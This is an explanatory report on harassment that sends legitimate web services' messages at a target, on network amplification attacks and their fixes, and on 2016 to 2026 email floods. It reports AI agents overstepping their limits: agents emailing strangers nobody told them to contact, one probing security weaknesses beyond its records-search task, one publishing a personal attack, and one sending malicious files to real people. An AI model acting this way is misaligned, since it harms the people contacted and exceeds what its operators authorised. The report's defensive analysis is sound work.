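# AI agents and the use of ordinary web services for harassment

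## How ordinary web functions can be turned against a person

Harassment through ordinary web services is the use of sign-up forms, notifications, booking pages, tip lines and similar functions to send messages, deliveries or official attention to a person who did not ask for them. These come from a legitimate business or public body rather than directly from the harasser, because someone filled in its form. People have done this by hand and with scripts since the 1990s, often by subscription bombing, or flooding a mailbox by entering its address in many services' sign-up forms. More recently, AI agents have also begun to fill in forms and write to strangers. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools such as a browser or an email account, so it can act as well as answer. Some agents have bothered people without anyone intending it.

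### Requester, relay and target

When a visitor enters an email address in the sign-up form of a newsletter for amateur gardeners, the newsletter's server sends a welcome message to that address. The visitor is the requester, and the address is usually her own. If she enters her neighbour's address instead, the website still works as designed, and the neighbour receives the welcome message and then an issue every week. The neighbour is now a target, meaning the person or organisation that receives the unwanted messages, visits or attention. The newsletter is a relay, meaning a legitimate service that sends something to one party at another's request.

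In *Untraceable Email Cluster Bombs* (2003), the security researchers Jakobsson and Menczer pointed out that a website cannot check whether an address belongs to the person entering it without writing to that address. Because a malicious request looks exactly like a wanted one, they asked how a court could hold the site liable for answering it. Websites still have this problem. Payer and Wüest (2026), in *Subscription Bombing*, call the services in such attacks "unwitting relays" and stress that attackers need not break into them or exploit any flaw in a mail server, since they use features that work as the owners intended.

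Newsletters are the simplest relay. Payer and Wüest also list password resets, account confirmations, customer-support forms, and false listings for jobs or apartments, the last of which bring the target enquiries from real people. A relay can also be an institution with staff, such as a hotel that takes a booking or a police force that reads tips from the public. The target may then receive a phone call or a visit.

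### Reflection and two ratios

Network engineers use the term "reflection" for making a relay send its response to a target instead of to the requester. The term comes from attacks that knock computers off the internet by flooding their connections. *Amplification Hell* (Rossow, 2014) describes an attacker who sends small requests to public servers and forges the return address so that the servers' answers go to the target. The attacker does not control the servers and uses only services that are open to anybody. The same is true of the visitor to the gardening site, but she does not need to forge anything because the form has a field for the recipient's address.

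Amplification is a separate property, though the two often occur together. Ryba, Orlinski and colleagues (2015), in *Amplification and DRDoS Attack Defense*, a survey of the network attacks, define it as triggering responses much larger than the requests, in bytes or in number of packets. The measure is a simple fraction:

amplification factor = what reaches the target ÷ what the attacker sent

Rossow counts only the bytes of content in each packet, while Ryba and colleagues also count the headers, so their figures for the same attack differ somewhat. In one example from Ryba and colleagues' survey, a 60-byte query to a server of the domain name system, the internet's address directory, can easily draw a 512-byte response, an amplification factor of about 8.5. The highest factor Rossow measured was 4,670. At that factor, an attacker needs only 0.02 percent of the bandwidth that the target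 receives.

For email it makes more sense to count messages. If the gardening newsletter is weekly and the neighbour does nothing about it, one form entry produces about 52 messages in a year, a factor of 52. If the site uses confirmed opt-in, it sends one message and no more unless the address's owner answers it, so the factor drops to one. Jakobsson and Menczer already saw that confirmation requests from enough sites would still fill a mailbox.

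Bytes and messages are a poor measure of what a person suffers, however. A router handles the ten-thousandth packet as it handled the first, but somebody has to look at each email and decide what to do with it. A second ratio covers this:

cost ratio = the target's cost ÷ the attacker's cost

In an example from Payer and Wüest, a target receives 1,000 unwanted emails, deletes 800 of them at one second each, and unsubscribes from the other 200 at 30 seconds each. That takes about 113 minutes, or $38 of working time at $20 an hour. They put the attacker's cost at $1, so the cost ratio is 38. The times and wage are assumptions, and the total leaves out any real messages lost in the clean-up. Unsubscribing accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the time. The cost ratio can also be high when the amplification factor is low. A single false booking has an amplification factor of one, but it may still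 take up an afternoon of the target's time with phone calls.

### Why the messages are hard to block

Mail filters rate a message mainly by the reputation of the sending server, by technical records that confirm the sending domain, and by its wording. Mail from relays scores well on all three. The relays' servers have good reputations because they mostly send mail that people want. The subject lines and texts differ from one service to the next and contain none of the phrases common in fraud. Payer and Wüest analysed mail from attacks in late 2024 and found that Microsoft's filter had rated more than 70 percent of the messages as not spam.

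Those ratings were reasonable for each email on its own, since each was a real welcome message or password reset from a real company. The harm came from the total, which no relay's records show because each relay may have received only one request. Payer and Wüest point out that the sites belong to different owners, so there is no central place where anybody could notice one requester visiting hundreds of them. The target can see the whole flood, but deleting it in bulk may also remove mail that the target needs.

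Network defenders face much the same difficulty. *UDP-Based Amplification Attacks*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, explains that reflected traffic is hard to detect because it comes from "large, trusted servers". Ryba and colleagues add that the traffic blends in with harmless communication and arrives from many uninvolved parties, which hides whoever set it off. An unwanted issue of the gardening newsletter likewise carries the newsletter's name, not the name of the visitor who entered the recipient's address.

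### What an agent is, and how it differs from a script

Jakobsson and Menczer used the word "agent" in their paper's subtitle to mean scripts. A script repeats steps that a programmer wrote in advance. When a website changes its form, the script may fail until somebody repairs it. An agent in the current sense starts from a goal stated in ordinary language. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a cycle in which the agent gathers context, takes action and observes the outcome. Software around the model, called a harness, keeps the cycle going. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) explains that for an agent with a browser, the context may be a screenshot of the page and the action may be a click, a scroll or an entry in a form. The agent then uses the result to choose its next action.

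No agreed definition separates AI agents from other software. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, required a system to work with little oversight, pursue a high-level goal through several steps of its own, change things outside the conversation, and handle loosely worded tasks. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) describes agentic systems as acting "without relying on pre-defined behavioral scripts".

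Agents make a practical difference to the abuse of relays because they can read a form their operator has never seen and work out what belongs in each field. Payer and Wüest tried this with newsletter subscriptions, and it worked.

An agent can also tailor text to the recipient. Kgomo's *When the Senders Are Machines* reproduces a September 2026 email in which an agent named a publishing tool's competitors, criticised the tool's marketing and offered to write a memo about it. Such a message takes longer to dismiss than a form letter, which increases the recipient's effort relative to the sender's.

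An agent can continue a task with nobody watching. In findings from the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues reported that two of the five browser agents in their index gave users no way to step in during a task. For 21 of the 30 products in the index, they found no documented practice of telling outsiders that they were dealing with an AI. Six products presented themselves to websites in ways that resembled a person's browser.

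### Intent, carelessness and overreach

An agent's operator, the person or organisation that sets it up and runs it, may use it to harass somebody on purpose. A careless operator may give an agent a broad goal and a means of contacting people without considering whom it will contact. An agent may also go beyond its instructions and do something the operator neither asked for nor could easily have expected. The target may receive the same messages in all three cases.

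The clearest examples involve carelessness. The emailexpert article *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam* describes a group of agents that, in December 2025, had access to an email account and the goal of doing "random acts of kindness". They sent unsolicited letters of appreciation to developers and educators, though nobody had told them to send email. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier printed a similar email he had received, whose sender claimed to be an autonomous agent with $4.75, a server and 24 hours to turn the money into $10. The email listed three rules from the operator, which banned borrowing the operator's identity, forging documents and posing as human but did not limit whom the agent could write to. The email is the only evidence for this story, but an operator could easily forget to set such a limit.

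*Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* (Sabin, 2026) describes an agent that overreached when given the task of finding Canadian divorce records from the early 1900s. When it ran into obstacles, it tested for security weaknesses as another way to get the records, although the task had nothing to do with hacking.

In many cases, it is hard to say whether the user or the software is responsible. After the software engineer Chris Boyd gave an agent called OpenClaw access to iMessage, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). Boyd blamed the software, which he called half-baked, though one could equally blame him for connecting an experimental program to his address book. Outsiders have even less information. Kgomo could not tell whether a person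 had used software to write to him or the software had contacted him by itself, nor who would be responsible for the exchange.

Whether the operator intended harassment matters more for defences than for the harm done. Training a model to refuse requests for harassment may stop an operator who makes such a request, but it does much less when the harassment results from a request to do something kind. A cap on how many strangers an agent may email applies in either case.

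### The evidence in late 2026

Agents have repeatedly and publicly caused unwanted contact. In September 2026, agents on a platform called iLands emailed strangers around the world (Koebler, *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, 2026). Another agent published a personal attack on the software maintainer Scott Shambaugh, who describes it in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026). During a safety test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent sent malicious files to real people, according to *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (Human Resources Director, 2026). Agents have also submitted false information, including a tip to a police website.

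As of early December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of anyone deliberately using an agent to flood a person through relays. The nearest cases differ in their purpose, target or use of AI. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, lists AkiraBot, a program that in 2025 put AI-written spam into the contact forms and chat windows of some 80,000 websites. Its purpose was to advertise a marketing service, and it singled out no individual. In June 2026 a man appeared in court on federal charges of cyberstalking a college student in Georgia (WSB-TV, *Man indicted in AI-fueled cyberstalking scheme targeting Georgia college student*, 2026). He is alleged to have acted maliciously against one person, but the alleged use of AI was to make fake nude images.

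In a test, Payer and Wüest had an agent fill in subscription forms, but they saw no indication that attackers were using commercial tools of that kind. Fear that agents will be used for harassment is widespread. The blog AI Weirdness has expressed concern about deliberate, large-scale harassment campaigns run with agents. On 14 November 2026, the researcher J. Nathan Matias asked in a public post whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment and intimidation. Matias expected both accidental and directed cases to become more common.

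The missing case has at least two possible explanations. One is price, since an attacker who only wants volume can already use a script to have a thousand emails sent for about a dollar, and Payer and Wüest judged that running agents at that scale would require a paid service. The other is that nobody would recognise such a case, because a person whose mailbox fills with newsletters cannot tell from the messages whether a script or an agent filled in the forms.

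## Network amplification attacks and the fixes that followed

Network engineers have dealt with reflection attacks since the late 1990s. They tried several defences, and researchers and volunteers counted the usable relays before and after some of them. This history gives some idea of what may work against the misuse of web forms and how long it may take.

The attacks depend on forged return addresses. Forgery is possible because routers use only the recipient's address to deliver a packet of data.

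### Smurf attacks and a changed default

The Smurf attacks of the late 1990s used ping, a small message that checks whether a machine is responding. Many networks had a broadcast address, and a ping to that address reached every machine on the network. In a 1998 advisory, the CERT Coordination Center, which collected reports of internet attacks, explained how attackers sent these pings to other people's networks with the target's address forged as the sender's. Each machine replied to the target, so a network of 200 machines could turn one ping into 200 replies. The attacks were named after one of the programs that automated them.

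The target had few options. Its router could discard the replies, but only after they had crowded the line from its internet provider. CERT advised targets to ask the provider for help and to write to the owners of the relays, who could end their part in the attacks by blocking broadcasts from outside. The owners had some reason to do this, since the replies could clog their own networks too, but many did not know it was happening. Internet News' *Net Still Wide Open to Smurfing* (2000) quotes the security consultant Craig Huegen, who said that people he alerted still told him they had wondered why their network was slow.

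At the end of 1998, a public list at netscan.org held 144,047 networks that would answer such pings, according to a post on a security mailing list (Epperson, 1998, *netscan.org*). An older registry had confirmed only 15,969, and Epperson suspected that the two projects might define "network" differently. Internet News reported that a separate survey in August 2000 found 125,102, including one that sent 10,545 replies to a single ping. By March 2004 the netscan.org list had shrunk to about 8,600, a drop of 94 percent in just over five years. The remaining networks also sent far fewer replies. *Source address validation* (Wilcox, 2004) reports that 82 percent of them sent only two or three, and that none sent more than 100, though networks that did so had once been common.

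A change in routers' default settings probably deserves much of the credit. The standard had required routers to pass on broadcasts from outside unless somebody switched the function off. *Changing the Default for Directed Broadcasts in Routers* (Senie, 1999) reversed the rule, so that new routers would block these broadcasts unless somebody switched the function on. Senie argued that on the internet's main routes, the function seemed to be useful only for attacks. Several manufacturers had already decided to make the change, as Senie told a mailing list of network operators that January (*Solution*, 1999). Another participant objected that a new default treated only a symptom, and that the real problem was people who configured routers badly. That is a fair description of the cause, but a default is useful because it also covers people who never look at the settings.

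A new default applies only to new or updated equipment, which may explain why the count was still so high in 2000. Huegen said at the time that the number of open networks had risen since a survey some months earlier. He added that the number of very large ones had fallen, partly because of the new defaults. Years later, engineers still disagreed about what had ended the attacks. One argued that only the public lists of open networks had worked. The security engineer Dobbins (2013) replied that the lists had helped but that "the real solution" was to have manufacturers change the default. The counts cannot be used to settle this because both remedies were in use at once. Huegen worried that published lists mainly helped attackers.

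### Larger answers from DNS, NTP and memcached

A Smurf attack multiplied traffic by getting many machines to reply. In the 2010s, attackers turned to servers that send large responses to small requests. They used services that run on UDP, a simple way of sending data in which a server can respond to the first packet it gets without checking who sent it. Web pages traditionally use TCP, which begins with a handshake in which the server replies to the stated address and waits for a response before sending any content. Attackers who have forged the address never see that reply, so they cannot complete the handshake.

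If a 60-byte query to a Domain Name System (DNS) server draws a 3,000-byte answer, the amplification factor is 3,000 ÷ 60 = 50. An attacker who sends such queries at 10 megabits per second directs 500 megabits per second at the target. DNS answers over UDP were once limited to 512 bytes, but a later extension allowed up to 4,096. Answers also grew when domain owners began adding digital signatures to protect their records from forgery, which made attacks stronger.

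Rossow lists three large attacks that used open DNS resolvers, servers that look up internet names for anyone who asks. In May 2012, attackers hit a financial exchange platform with 167 gigabits of traffic per second. In March 2013, an attack on the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus reached 300 gigabits per second. That August, an attack of 100 gigabits per second brought down GreenNet, an internet provider that hosted human rights groups. Rossow presumed that the motive was political.

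To learn what other services could do, Rossow looked for the request that drew the largest reply from each of 14 types of service, sent it to many servers and measured the replies. Servers of the same type differed widely, so the table gives the average for all servers and for the 10% with the largest replies.

| Service | Ordinary purpose | Average factor | Factor for the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
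| SNMP | Monitoring network devices | 6.3 | 11.3 |
| DNS, open resolvers | Looking up names for anybody | 28.7 | 64.1 |
| DNS, authoritative servers | Holding a domain's official records | 54.6 | 98.3 |
| Quake 3 | Running online games | 63.9 | 82.8 |
| CharGen | Testing connections with random text | 358.8 | not calculated |
| NTP | Setting computers' clocks | 556.9 | 4,670 |

CISA later used Rossow's measurements in its alert. They show what the servers could do under the worst request Rossow had found, which was more than attackers had achieved by then. But attackers were already quick, and used one of Rossow's bait servers in an attack 14 minutes after a scan first found it.

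NTP's very high amplification factor came from a debugging command, unrelated to timekeeping, that returned a list of a server's recent visitors. An eight-byte request could produce up to 100 packets of 440 bytes each. In the summer of 2013, Rossow saw no sign that attackers were searching for servers that accepted the command, and warned manufacturers and response teams before publishing. By February 2014, an NTP attack on a French hosting company had reached 400 gigabits per second, the largest reported until then. Rossow had acknowledged that publication might give attackers ideas, but nobody has established whether it did.

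Memcached, a program that websites use to keep data in fast memory, had a much higher factor, up to 51,000 according to GitHub's *February 28th DDoS Incident Report* (2018). It is meant for a company's own machines, but some owners had left it open to the internet by mistake. The attack on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, peaked at 1.35 terabits per second and came from tens of thousands of machines in more than a thousand networks. If every relay had reached the maximum factor, the attacker would have needed only about 26 megabits per second, roughly the speed of a household connection.

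GitHub was down for five minutes and unreliable for another four. It recovered by sending its traffic through Akamai, a company with far more network capacity, which discarded the attack packets. Large companies can buy this kind of protection, but some smaller organisations cannot afford it. This protection also leaves the relays open for the next attack.

### Notifying the owners of NTP servers

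Owners of NTP servers could switch off the debugging command and still provide the time to everybody, but most did not know they needed to. Kührer, Hupperich and colleagues scanned the internet every week from November 2013 for servers that still accepted the command (*Exit from Hell?*, 2014). They worked with response teams and manufacturers on public instructions, and sent lists of vulnerable addresses to contacts at hundreds of large internet providers.

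On 15 December 2013 the team counted 1,651,199 servers that accepted the command. By 24 February 2014, ten weeks later, the count had fallen 92 percent to 126,080. Another scan that June found 87,463. To check that the drop wasn't caused by networks blocking its scanner, the team used a second scanner at a different address. It found some servers that the first had missed, but too few to change the result.

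Kührer and colleagues also tracked a wider group of NTP servers, which amplified a less dangerous command by a factor of about 24. The same change of settings would have fixed these servers, and the public instructions applied to them, but the team notified only owners whose servers also accepted the more dangerous command. The number of servers in the whole group fell by only about a third. Excluding those that accepted the more dangerous command, it fell from about 5.7 million to 4.7 million, or 18 percent. The true improvement was probably somewhat larger, because some owners may have fixed only the more dangerous command, which would have added their servers to this remaining group.

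The contrast suggests that direct messages work better than advice on a website, but the more dangerous command also attracted more publicity, and the team wrote that it could not prove which of its actions had helped. The largest weekly drop, 43 percent, came when the team sent out a complete list twice and two new public advisories appeared. After talking with providers, the team had the impression that repeated reminders helped.

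Personal contacts also seem to have mattered. Only 2.6 percent of the vulnerable servers in the United States remained open in February, compared with 35 percent in France and 48 percent in Taiwan. The team knew more people at American and European providers than elsewhere, though the French figure shows that being in Europe was not enough. A few providers could also fix many servers at once. In 73 networks, more than 100 vulnerable servers disappeared and none remained, which suggests that the providers had blocked the traffic for all their customers. Nine of the 96 networks with the most vulnerable servers still had more than half of those servers open.

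DNS was much harder to clean up. The same weekly scans found between 23 and 25.5 million open resolvers, with no lasting decline. Many were home routers whose internet addresses changed often. After one week, only 48 percent of the DNS relays were still at their original address, compared with 94 percent of NTP servers in the wider group. A list of DNS addresses is therefore about half out of date within a week, and the owners of the devices are often householders who have never heard of DNS.

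### Rate limits and handshakes

The owner of an open resolver can restrict it to known users. NLnet Labs (2014), a Dutch maker of DNS software, pointed out that this restriction does not suit authoritative servers, which have to answer a wide audience. A public sign-up form has the same problem.

For such servers, developers introduced response rate limiting. The server counts the answers it sends to each block of neighbouring addresses over a given time. Once the count exceeds a cap, it sends shortened answers, and a genuine requester that gets one can ask again over TCP. The target of a forged request receives only the shortened answer, because it never sent a request and so has no reason to retry. Without the TCP option, an attacker could use up the target's allowance with forged requests and cut it off from the service.

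Rossow calculated how much traffic would reach a target if every server answered any one address at most once a second. The 1,404 authoritative DNS servers in the test that used digital signatures would send a combined total of less than 100 megabits per second, a large improvement. But the roughly 1.45 million NTP servers, with an average answer of about 4,450 bytes, would still send about 52 gigabits per second (1,450,000 × 4,450 × 8 bits). That would overwhelm the target even though every server stayed within its limit.

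How well a limit works also depends on what the server counts. A target may own a block of addresses on one connection, so separate limits for each address can add up to a very large total. Rossow therefore recommended one limit for the entire block. Website owners must similarly choose whether to count requests by visitor, recipient or something else.

A more thorough remedy is for the server to check that the requester can receive data at its stated address. The server first sends a short code, and sends the full answer only if the requester returns it. Confirmed opt-in does much the same for newsletters. Some newer UDP services already had such a step when Rossow wrote, but it causes a delay and is hard to add to an old service without shutting out old software.

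A TCP handshake can also generate unwanted traffic, because many servers resend their first reply in case it was lost when they get no response. Kührer and colleagues found that 47 percent of the web servers they reached sent it at least six times, and about 2.8 million machines running Telnet, an old remote-login service, amplified requests by a factor of 20. When the researchers' machine rejected the connection, about 94 percent of web servers stopped after one reply. A confirmation step therefore works best if the server sends only one request and stops when the recipient refuses.

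### Why networks were slow to check return addresses

All of these remedies leave forgery possible. Source-address validation is meant to prevent it. Ferguson and Senie (2000), in *Network Ingress Filtering*, recommended that internet providers check packets arriving from their customers. The provider knows which addresses it has given each customer, so its router can drop any packet with a different source address. Engineers usually call the recommendation BCP 38, after its number in a series of best current practices. The filtering also helps with tracing, because a true source address leads back to the network that sent the packet.

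The provider pays for the filter, but the benefit goes mostly to people on other networks. It has to set up the rules, update them when customers' addresses change, and handle complaints when the rules block legitimate traffic. Ferguson and Senie themselves warned that the filters could break some services, including an early system for mobile connections. The filter stops the provider's customers from using forged addresses to attack people on other networks, but it doesn't protect those customers from attacks sent from networks without a filter. A provider therefore loses little by not filtering, and an attacker needs only one provider that doesn't filter.

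Ferguson and Senie appealed to the good of the internet community and to each administrator's responsibility. They could also offer the provider some direct advantages, such as easier tracing of attackers on its own network. Later efforts still relied largely on goodwill. *Martians Among Us* (Anghel, Lone and colleagues, 2025) describes an industry scheme, Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security, that recommends, but does not require, that network operators prevent forged addresses.

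Adoption nevertheless appears to have improved, judging by the Spoofer project, in which volunteers run a program that tries to send packets with forged addresses. Rossow reported the project's figures for August 2013, when 24.6 percent of tested networks allowed forgery and another 13.9 percent allowed it in part. In November 2026, *State of IP Spoofing*, from CAIDA, the internet research centre that runs the project, covered 777 networks tested over the previous year on IPv4, the older and still common internet address system. The count excludes connections through equipment that rewrites addresses. Of the 777 networks, 18 percent allowed forgery, 8 percent allowed it in part and 74 percent blocked it. On IPv6, the newer system, 71 percent of 842 networks blocked it.

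The share of networks that allowed at least some forgery thus fell from about 38 percent to 26 percent in 13 years. The trend is only approximate, because the two figures cover different networks and volunteers chose which ones to test. Individual networks can take years to fix. CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Sep 2025* (2025), one of its monthly notices to North American operators, lists a network that still allowed forgery nine years after volunteers first managed to forge an address there in September 2016. CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Mar 2026* (2026) records it as fixed, along with five others that month.

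A network that passes the Spoofer test may still have gaps in its filters. Anghel and colleagues examined route measurements from 2017 to 2023 for packets with sender addresses that should never appear on the public internet, such as those that home networks use internally. They found 14,463 networks that had let such packets through. When they compared these networks with recent Spoofer results, 63 percent were recorded as blocking forgery. This suggests that many operators' filters are incomplete. Some of the packets probably came from badly configured equipment, though, and letting them pass does not prove that a customer could forge a target's address.

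Nearly half of network-level flooding attacks still involve forged addresses, according to Anghel (2026) in *Aliens Among Us*. That figure includes attackers who flood the target directly from a false address, so reflection presumably accounts for less. *Grey Rhino Warning* (2025) argues that IPv6 is becoming well suited to amplification attacks. The NTP clean-up depended on scanning every address, and IPv6 has far too many for that.

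### Where the comparison with web forms ends

A visitor who enters her neighbour's email address in a web form does not need to forge a network address. Her computer connects to the website from its own address and completes the handshake, so even a provider that follows BCP 38 perfectly will let the request through. Ferguson and Senie wrote that their filter does "absolutely nothing" against floods from valid addresses, and a flood of sign-up requests comes from valid addresses.

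Unlike the DNS servers of 2013, the website records the real network address of the machine that submitted the form, though this address may belong to a cloud company or an office with hundreds of people. Signed requests from agents could also identify the software or its operator, but a requester with a verified identity could still enter a stranger's email address.

The other fixes are easier to apply to web services, but they worked best on functions that hardly anyone needed. Router owners could block outside broadcasts, and NTP operators could disable a debugging command, without inconveniencing ordinary users, but a newsletter needs its sign-up form. The nearest equivalent to the new router default would be sign-up software with confirmed opt-in already switched on.

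## Email floods from sign-up forms and support desks, 2016 to 2026

Payer and Wüest trace subscription bombing to the early years of the public internet. They mention a stockbroker who received 25,000 emails in a 1996 attack, and say further attacks came in waves. The August 2016 wave was large enough to force companies that send newsletters to respond.

### The attacks of August 2016

Over the weekend of 13 and 14 August 2016, unknown attackers entered more than 100 government email addresses into sign-up forms across the web. Their scripts made over 1,000 sign-ups a minute, according to *Subscription Bombing: COI, CAPTCHA, and the Next Generation of Mail Bombs* (Spamhaus, 2016). Spamhaus publishes lists of spam sources, which many internet providers use to block mail. Payer and Wüest describe the targets as US government addresses, but Spamhaus's chief executive, Steve Linford, said at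 the time, in a comment reprinted by CircleID (2016), that they belonged to various countries.

The security journalist Brian Krebs was another target, and described the flood on his site, KrebsOnSecurity (2016). From about nine on Saturday morning, a new message arrived every two or three seconds. In the time he took to deal with one page of messages, another page or two came in. The clean-up took him almost a day of work, and when he published his account the following Thursday, he was still receiving one or two newsletters a minute.

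Confirmed opt-in is a standard protection against false sign-ups, but Spamhaus found that it had helped little, because the confirmation emails alone could fill a mailbox. Jakobsson and Menczer had predicted this in 2003. At one company, the attackers signed up nine addresses about 9,000 times each in two weeks, which produced 81,000 confirmation emails, or about one every two minutes for each address. About half of the attack used new website accounts instead of newsletters. The websites ran WordPress, a popular blogging program, which emailed the login details to the target.

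Krebs wrote that only a minority of the newsletters in his mailbox had asked for confirmation, while Linford said most of the lists in the attack had used confirmed opt-in and had subscribed nobody. Some of Krebs's readers thought his own screenshot mostly showed confirmation requests. The two men may have seen different parts of the attack. Krebs also noticed that some lists sent reminders when he did not confirm, which removes part of the benefit of confirmed opt-in.

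Confirmed opt-in makes little difference in the first hours of a flood but a large difference afterwards. If an attacker signs a target up for 10,000 weekly newsletters, the target first receives 10,000 confirmation requests or welcome messages. If all the newsletters use confirmed opt-in without reminders, the messages then stop. If none of them use it, the target then receives about one newsletter a minute, since a week has 10,080 minutes. Krebs was still receiving messages at close to that rate several days later, though some may have come from new sign-ups.

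Spamhaus responded by adding the largest sources of the flood to its blocklist, including some of the biggest email service providers, which send newsletters for other businesses. By Monday the providers were hearing from clients whose marketing emails no longer arrived. The blocking hurt clients who had done nothing wrong, and Spamhaus wrote that it had not been happy to do it. But it gave the providers a reason to act, which internet providers never had for filtering forged return addresses. Within days, many were asking their clients to tighten their forms. They exchanged lists of the targeted addresses and of the machines that had made the sign-ups in a chat channel that the email consultancy Word to the Wise had set up. Word to the Wise's *August 2016* (2016) records that the attackers also targeted people in the email industry. The consultancy and Spamhaus both had their mailboxes flooded.

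For the longer term, Spamhaus recommended that every form combine confirmed opt-in with a CAPTCHA, a test meant to distinguish people from software. Few companies took the advice. Nobody publicly identified the attackers or their motive. Spamhaus suspected the attack was a trial run for a tool that somebody would soon sell, and by the following year sellers were openly offering such services.

### ProPublica in 2017

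A year later, a flood hit ProPublica, an investigative newsroom in the United States. Its reporter Julia Angwin describes the attack in *How Journalists Fought Back Against Crippling Email Bombs* (Angwin, 2017). She and three colleagues had written about technology companies whose services helped extremist websites make money. One colleague, Lauren Kirchner, had contacted about 70 such websites for comment and had spent the weekend receiving threats and insults. On a Tuesday in August, Angwin checked her mailbox after an hour away and found 360 new messages, all confirming newsletter subscriptions or accounts. Kirchner and another colleague, Jeff Larson, were receiving similar floods. The third colleague, whose address was not on ProPublica's website, received nothing unusual.

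At 360 messages an hour, Angwin's flood was much slower than Krebs's, but it did more damage because ProPublica ran its own mail server. By noon the messages to three people had clogged the spam filters, and most of the newsroom could not send or receive email. ProPublica then rejected all mail to the three reporters so that everybody else could work. The three later got their accounts back but lost a week's worth of messages. When a flood hit another reporter the next day, the technical staff blocked his address immediately and the system kept running. This protected the organisation, but it also meant that nobody could email the reporter, which is presumably what the attackers wanted.

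Larson tried to find out who was responsible. Many of the messages came from WordPress blogs, so he asked the owners of nearly 500 of them for any information about the accounts in the reporters' names. Only a handful answered. One owner had posted on his blog once, in 2012, and was shocked to find that it had 2,800 registered users. A small hosting company provided its records, but the IP address in them belonged to Tor, a network that hides where its users connect from. A ProPublica newsletter blamed hate groups for the flood. The timing and the threats to Kirchner make that plausible, but Larson's search did not confirm it.

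The poor response contrasts with the rapid NTP clean-up of 2013 and 2014, although Larson was asking for evidence rather than a change of settings. Still, someone who has forgotten about a blog is unlikely to respond to either request. Larson also had no one to turn to like the large internet providers, which could fix many NTP servers at once. Automattic, which sells WordPress hosting, could identify only 312 of the emails as coming through its own systems and said it had no control over sites hosted elsewhere.

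An industry working group had meanwhile proposed a technical label for confirmation emails, so that a mail provider that noticed a flood could hold back all labelled messages to one address. The label would also include the network address of whoever had filled in the form, and Angwin was uneasy that this would expose ordinary subscribers too. Some large companies adopted the label, but it was voluntary, and many of the forms belonged to people who did not use a bulk email company. Mailchimp, one of the largest such companies, said it had introduced the label. Around the same time, it stopped requiring confirmed opt-in by default outside the European Union. Angwin pointed out that more newsletters would keep coming after a future attack because of this change.

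### Measurements from late 2024

These accounts come from targets and from companies caught up in the attacks. Payer and Wüest instead used mail records to measure a series of floods. Wüest's employer, the Swiss email security company xorlab, collected the records from midsize and large European customers between 9 October and 4 December 2024, and the companies and individuals involved had to consent. The records included each message's time, sender and subject line, some technical information, and a disguised version of the recipient's address.

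The data cover 24 attack waves and 46,970 unwanted emails. The average wave brought 1,957 emails, at 1,516 an hour, to people who normally received fewer than ten an hour. Waves ranged from 81 emails to 4,847, and the largest arrived in under two hours, at 3,387 emails an hour, or nearly one a second.

Most of the targets were directors or more senior managers whose addresses were public or easy to guess. Attackers hit 71 percent of them once, 18 percent twice and 12 percent three times. Those shares fit a group of 17 people, with 12 hit once, three hit twice and two hit three times, which adds up to the 24 waves. The study describes individual attacks in detail, but it is too small to show how common they are or who usually suffers them. It also leaves out private individuals, because all the targets worked at companies that paid for email security.

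Half of the waves came on a Friday, and 80 percent began in the morning. None began between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. Payer and Wüest infer that the attackers had looked up their targets' working hours. They suggest that an attacker who plans to phone the target, or to use the target's account on another service, needs the target or that service to be available.

Two of the targets were senior managers at the same large international company. One received 999 emails in about 65 minutes on 3 December, and the other received 719 in about the same time the next day. The two floods had no sending domains in common, so blocking every domain from the first would not have stopped any of the second. Other attacks shared only a few domains, which suggests that attackers choose from a very large pool of relays.

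The two managers also received 126 password-reset emails, apparently sent only to add to the volume. Such emails can be a sign of an attempt to break into the target's accounts, but most of these came from food and lifestyle websites, and many were for accounts the attackers had just created. Neither manager reported any trouble with an account afterwards. Payer and Wüest suspect, without direct evidence, that the attackers meant to follow up with a fake support call and install ransomware, software that locks a company's files until it pays, but did not succeed.

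Microsoft's filter rated about 28 percent of the messages as likely spam, which by default goes to the junk folder. At the flood's average hourly rate, more than 1,000 messages an hour would still have reached the inbox.

### Motives and prices

Payer and Wüest give harassment or revenge as one of several reasons for flooding a mailbox. The attacker might be a former partner, an employee who did not get a raise, or somebody angry at a public figure. Krebs had already suffered a flood in July 2012, and later traced the service behind it to a man in Ukraine who was involved in selling stolen payment cards. In early 2025, an email account of the US government's DOGE office reportedly filled with spam after the office demanded status updates from federal workers.

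Other attackers flood an inbox to hide one particular email. In a 2024 case, a target found among the unwanted messages a receipt for a new iPhone that somebody had bought with the target's card details. Attackers may also try to overload an organisation's mail server, sometimes demanding money to stop.

A flood can also make a fake offer of help believable. The attacker fills an employee's mailbox, then calls and claims to be from the company's IT department. If the employee gives the caller access to the computer, the attacker can install software on it. The security company Rapid7 reported several such incidents in 2024 and linked them to the ransomware group Black Basta. The group's leaked internal messages later confirmed that it used the method.

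Attackers still use email floods this way. Fortra's *Mail Bombing as a Pretext* (2026) describes attackers who contact employees on Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat and calling program, just as the flood peaks. *Free Tenants, Fake Help Desks* (McNeese, 2026) recounts a security analyst's eight weeks of watching one such attacker, who adapted each time defenders got the domains in use blocked. According to MSSP Alert, the security company Darktrace counted 200,000 flood emails in April 2025 and more than 20 million that July. These figures come from one vendor, and the rise may partly reflect better detection or a few very large attacks.

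Nobody knows what share of these floods is harassment. The messages look the same whatever the motive, and a target who hangs up on a fake support call, or never gets one, may reasonably conclude that the sender only wanted to harass them. Security companies mostly see attacks on businesses, where fraud is profitable, so their reports probably understate attacks over personal grudges.

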